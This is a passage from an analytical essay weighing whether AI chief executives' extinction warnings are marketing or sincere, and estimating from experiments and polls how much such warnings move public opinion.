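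The usual argument that AI companies issue warnings to raise money is based on timing, which is weak evidence because a company that warns every few weeks and raises money every few months will always have warned shortly before raising money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. In the same report, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the chief executives' warnings partly fundraising and partly ego. Showing that the warnings helped would require comparing companies that warn with similar companies that don't, and companies that don't warn also attract a great deal of money. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests instead that ChatGPT attracted the investment,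 which then led to the fears.

Serazio's own research also fits poorly with the charge that the warnings are a pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted empowerment and efficiency, with help for book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. The companies don't advertise danger when they buy airtime to reach the public, so if the warnings are a pitch, they are aimed at investors, though the public hears them too.

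Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gave the fullest reply. He co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, so he is not neutral, but his facts are easy to check. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Amodei discussed the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology. Several people have also made sacrifices to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

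Hinton had worked at Google for over a decade, so he belongs on that list more than among the outsiders, where Alexander puts him. In a news report reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), he said part of him regretted his life's work.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi argued that resignations are also evidence against the charge that AI companies want to spread fear. If they did, he argued, they would not discourage their staff from talking about the danger, and worried employees would not have to quit before speaking. Evan Hubinger does not fit this argument well, because he gave his 10 per cent estimate while working at Anthropic and kept his job. But he was unusual: when Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed laboratory staff about extinction, most of those willing to speak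 had already left.

*Follow the Power*, a newsletter by amuse on X that supports Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, gives a little more detail for the theory that non-profit groups promoted Jacob Coxon's exit. It reports that professional advocates were sharing Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and that some of their organisations receive money from a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early investment in Anthropic. The newsletter acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. The activity it describes looks more like a campaign for regulation than an advertisement for Anthropic, because Coxon had accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and most firms would not want that publicity before a share sale.

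Alexander doesn't discuss how his evidence that Amodei is sincere makes Amodei's general warning less informative. If Amodei has believed in the danger since 2013, he would probably have kept warning about it whatever the models of 2026 could do. In terms of the earlier calculation with Bayes's rule, the chance that he would warn even if there were no danger stays high, because he might be sincerely mistaken. His general warning is honest, but a listener who knows his history learns little from hearing it again. His specific claim, that AI had begun advancing much faster since about the summer, is more informative because he had not been saying it for thirteen years.

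The charge that the warnings are marketing is a weak explanation of why these people give them, though it explains somewhat better why investors don't mind them. Public opinion depends more on what listeners suspect than on what is true, and Engagious's July focus groups suggest that many conservatives suspected fearmongering.

### From a survey screen to a news event

Everyone in an experiment reads the warning, and hardly anyone argues against it, so a real warning could have a smaller effect. It could also have a larger one for other reasons.

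The experimental effect can be converted into percentage points for comparison with the polls. When the average on a scale from 1 to 5 rises by 0.28, the shares of people above each of its four steps rise by 7 percentage points on average. A poll that measured the share above one of those steps would therefore record a rise of roughly 7 points if everybody read the headlines. Only 69 per cent said that they had followed the news in September, which lowers the expected rise to about 5 points, well within the uncertainty around the 3-point rise that Reuters/Ipsos found. The questions were different, so the agreement is loose, but the experiments gave no reason to expect a large jump in the polls after the September warnings.

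The people who miss the news are often those it would affect most. Suppose half the public is new to the subject and would move 12 points on hearing the arguments, as the Harvard newcomers did, while the other half is well read and would move 3. If everyone were made to listen, the average rise would be 7.5 points. If only 30 per cent of the newcomers but 90 per cent of the well-read came across the story, it would be about 3 points (0.5 × 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3).

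The public hears replies to the warnings as well as the warnings themselves. Within days of Amodei's essay, people could hear Trump reject limits on AI and columnists call the whole affair a stunt. The AI Impacts result suggests that such replies could cancel much of a warning's effect. An experiment that shows people only one side will miss this reduction.

Experiments, however, start late. When Hoes and Gilardi began theirs in February 2024, the extinction statement was eight months old, and many people in the control group must already have come across the idea. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the first one. Reading five rewritten headlines in a survey is also a weaker experience than following a real event, which goes on for weeks, comes up in conversation with friends, and may involve something that actually happened, as the break-in did.

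We also don't know how long any of these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions right after the headlines, Kestin and Soares polled their audience on the night of the event, and no randomised experiment on extinction warnings appears to have included a follow-up survey weeks later. Such a follow-up would not be very difficult. If the effect of 0.28 had halved after a month, and ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, researchers would need roughly 1,150 people in each group to detect the remaining effect, which is about as many as each group had in June 2024.
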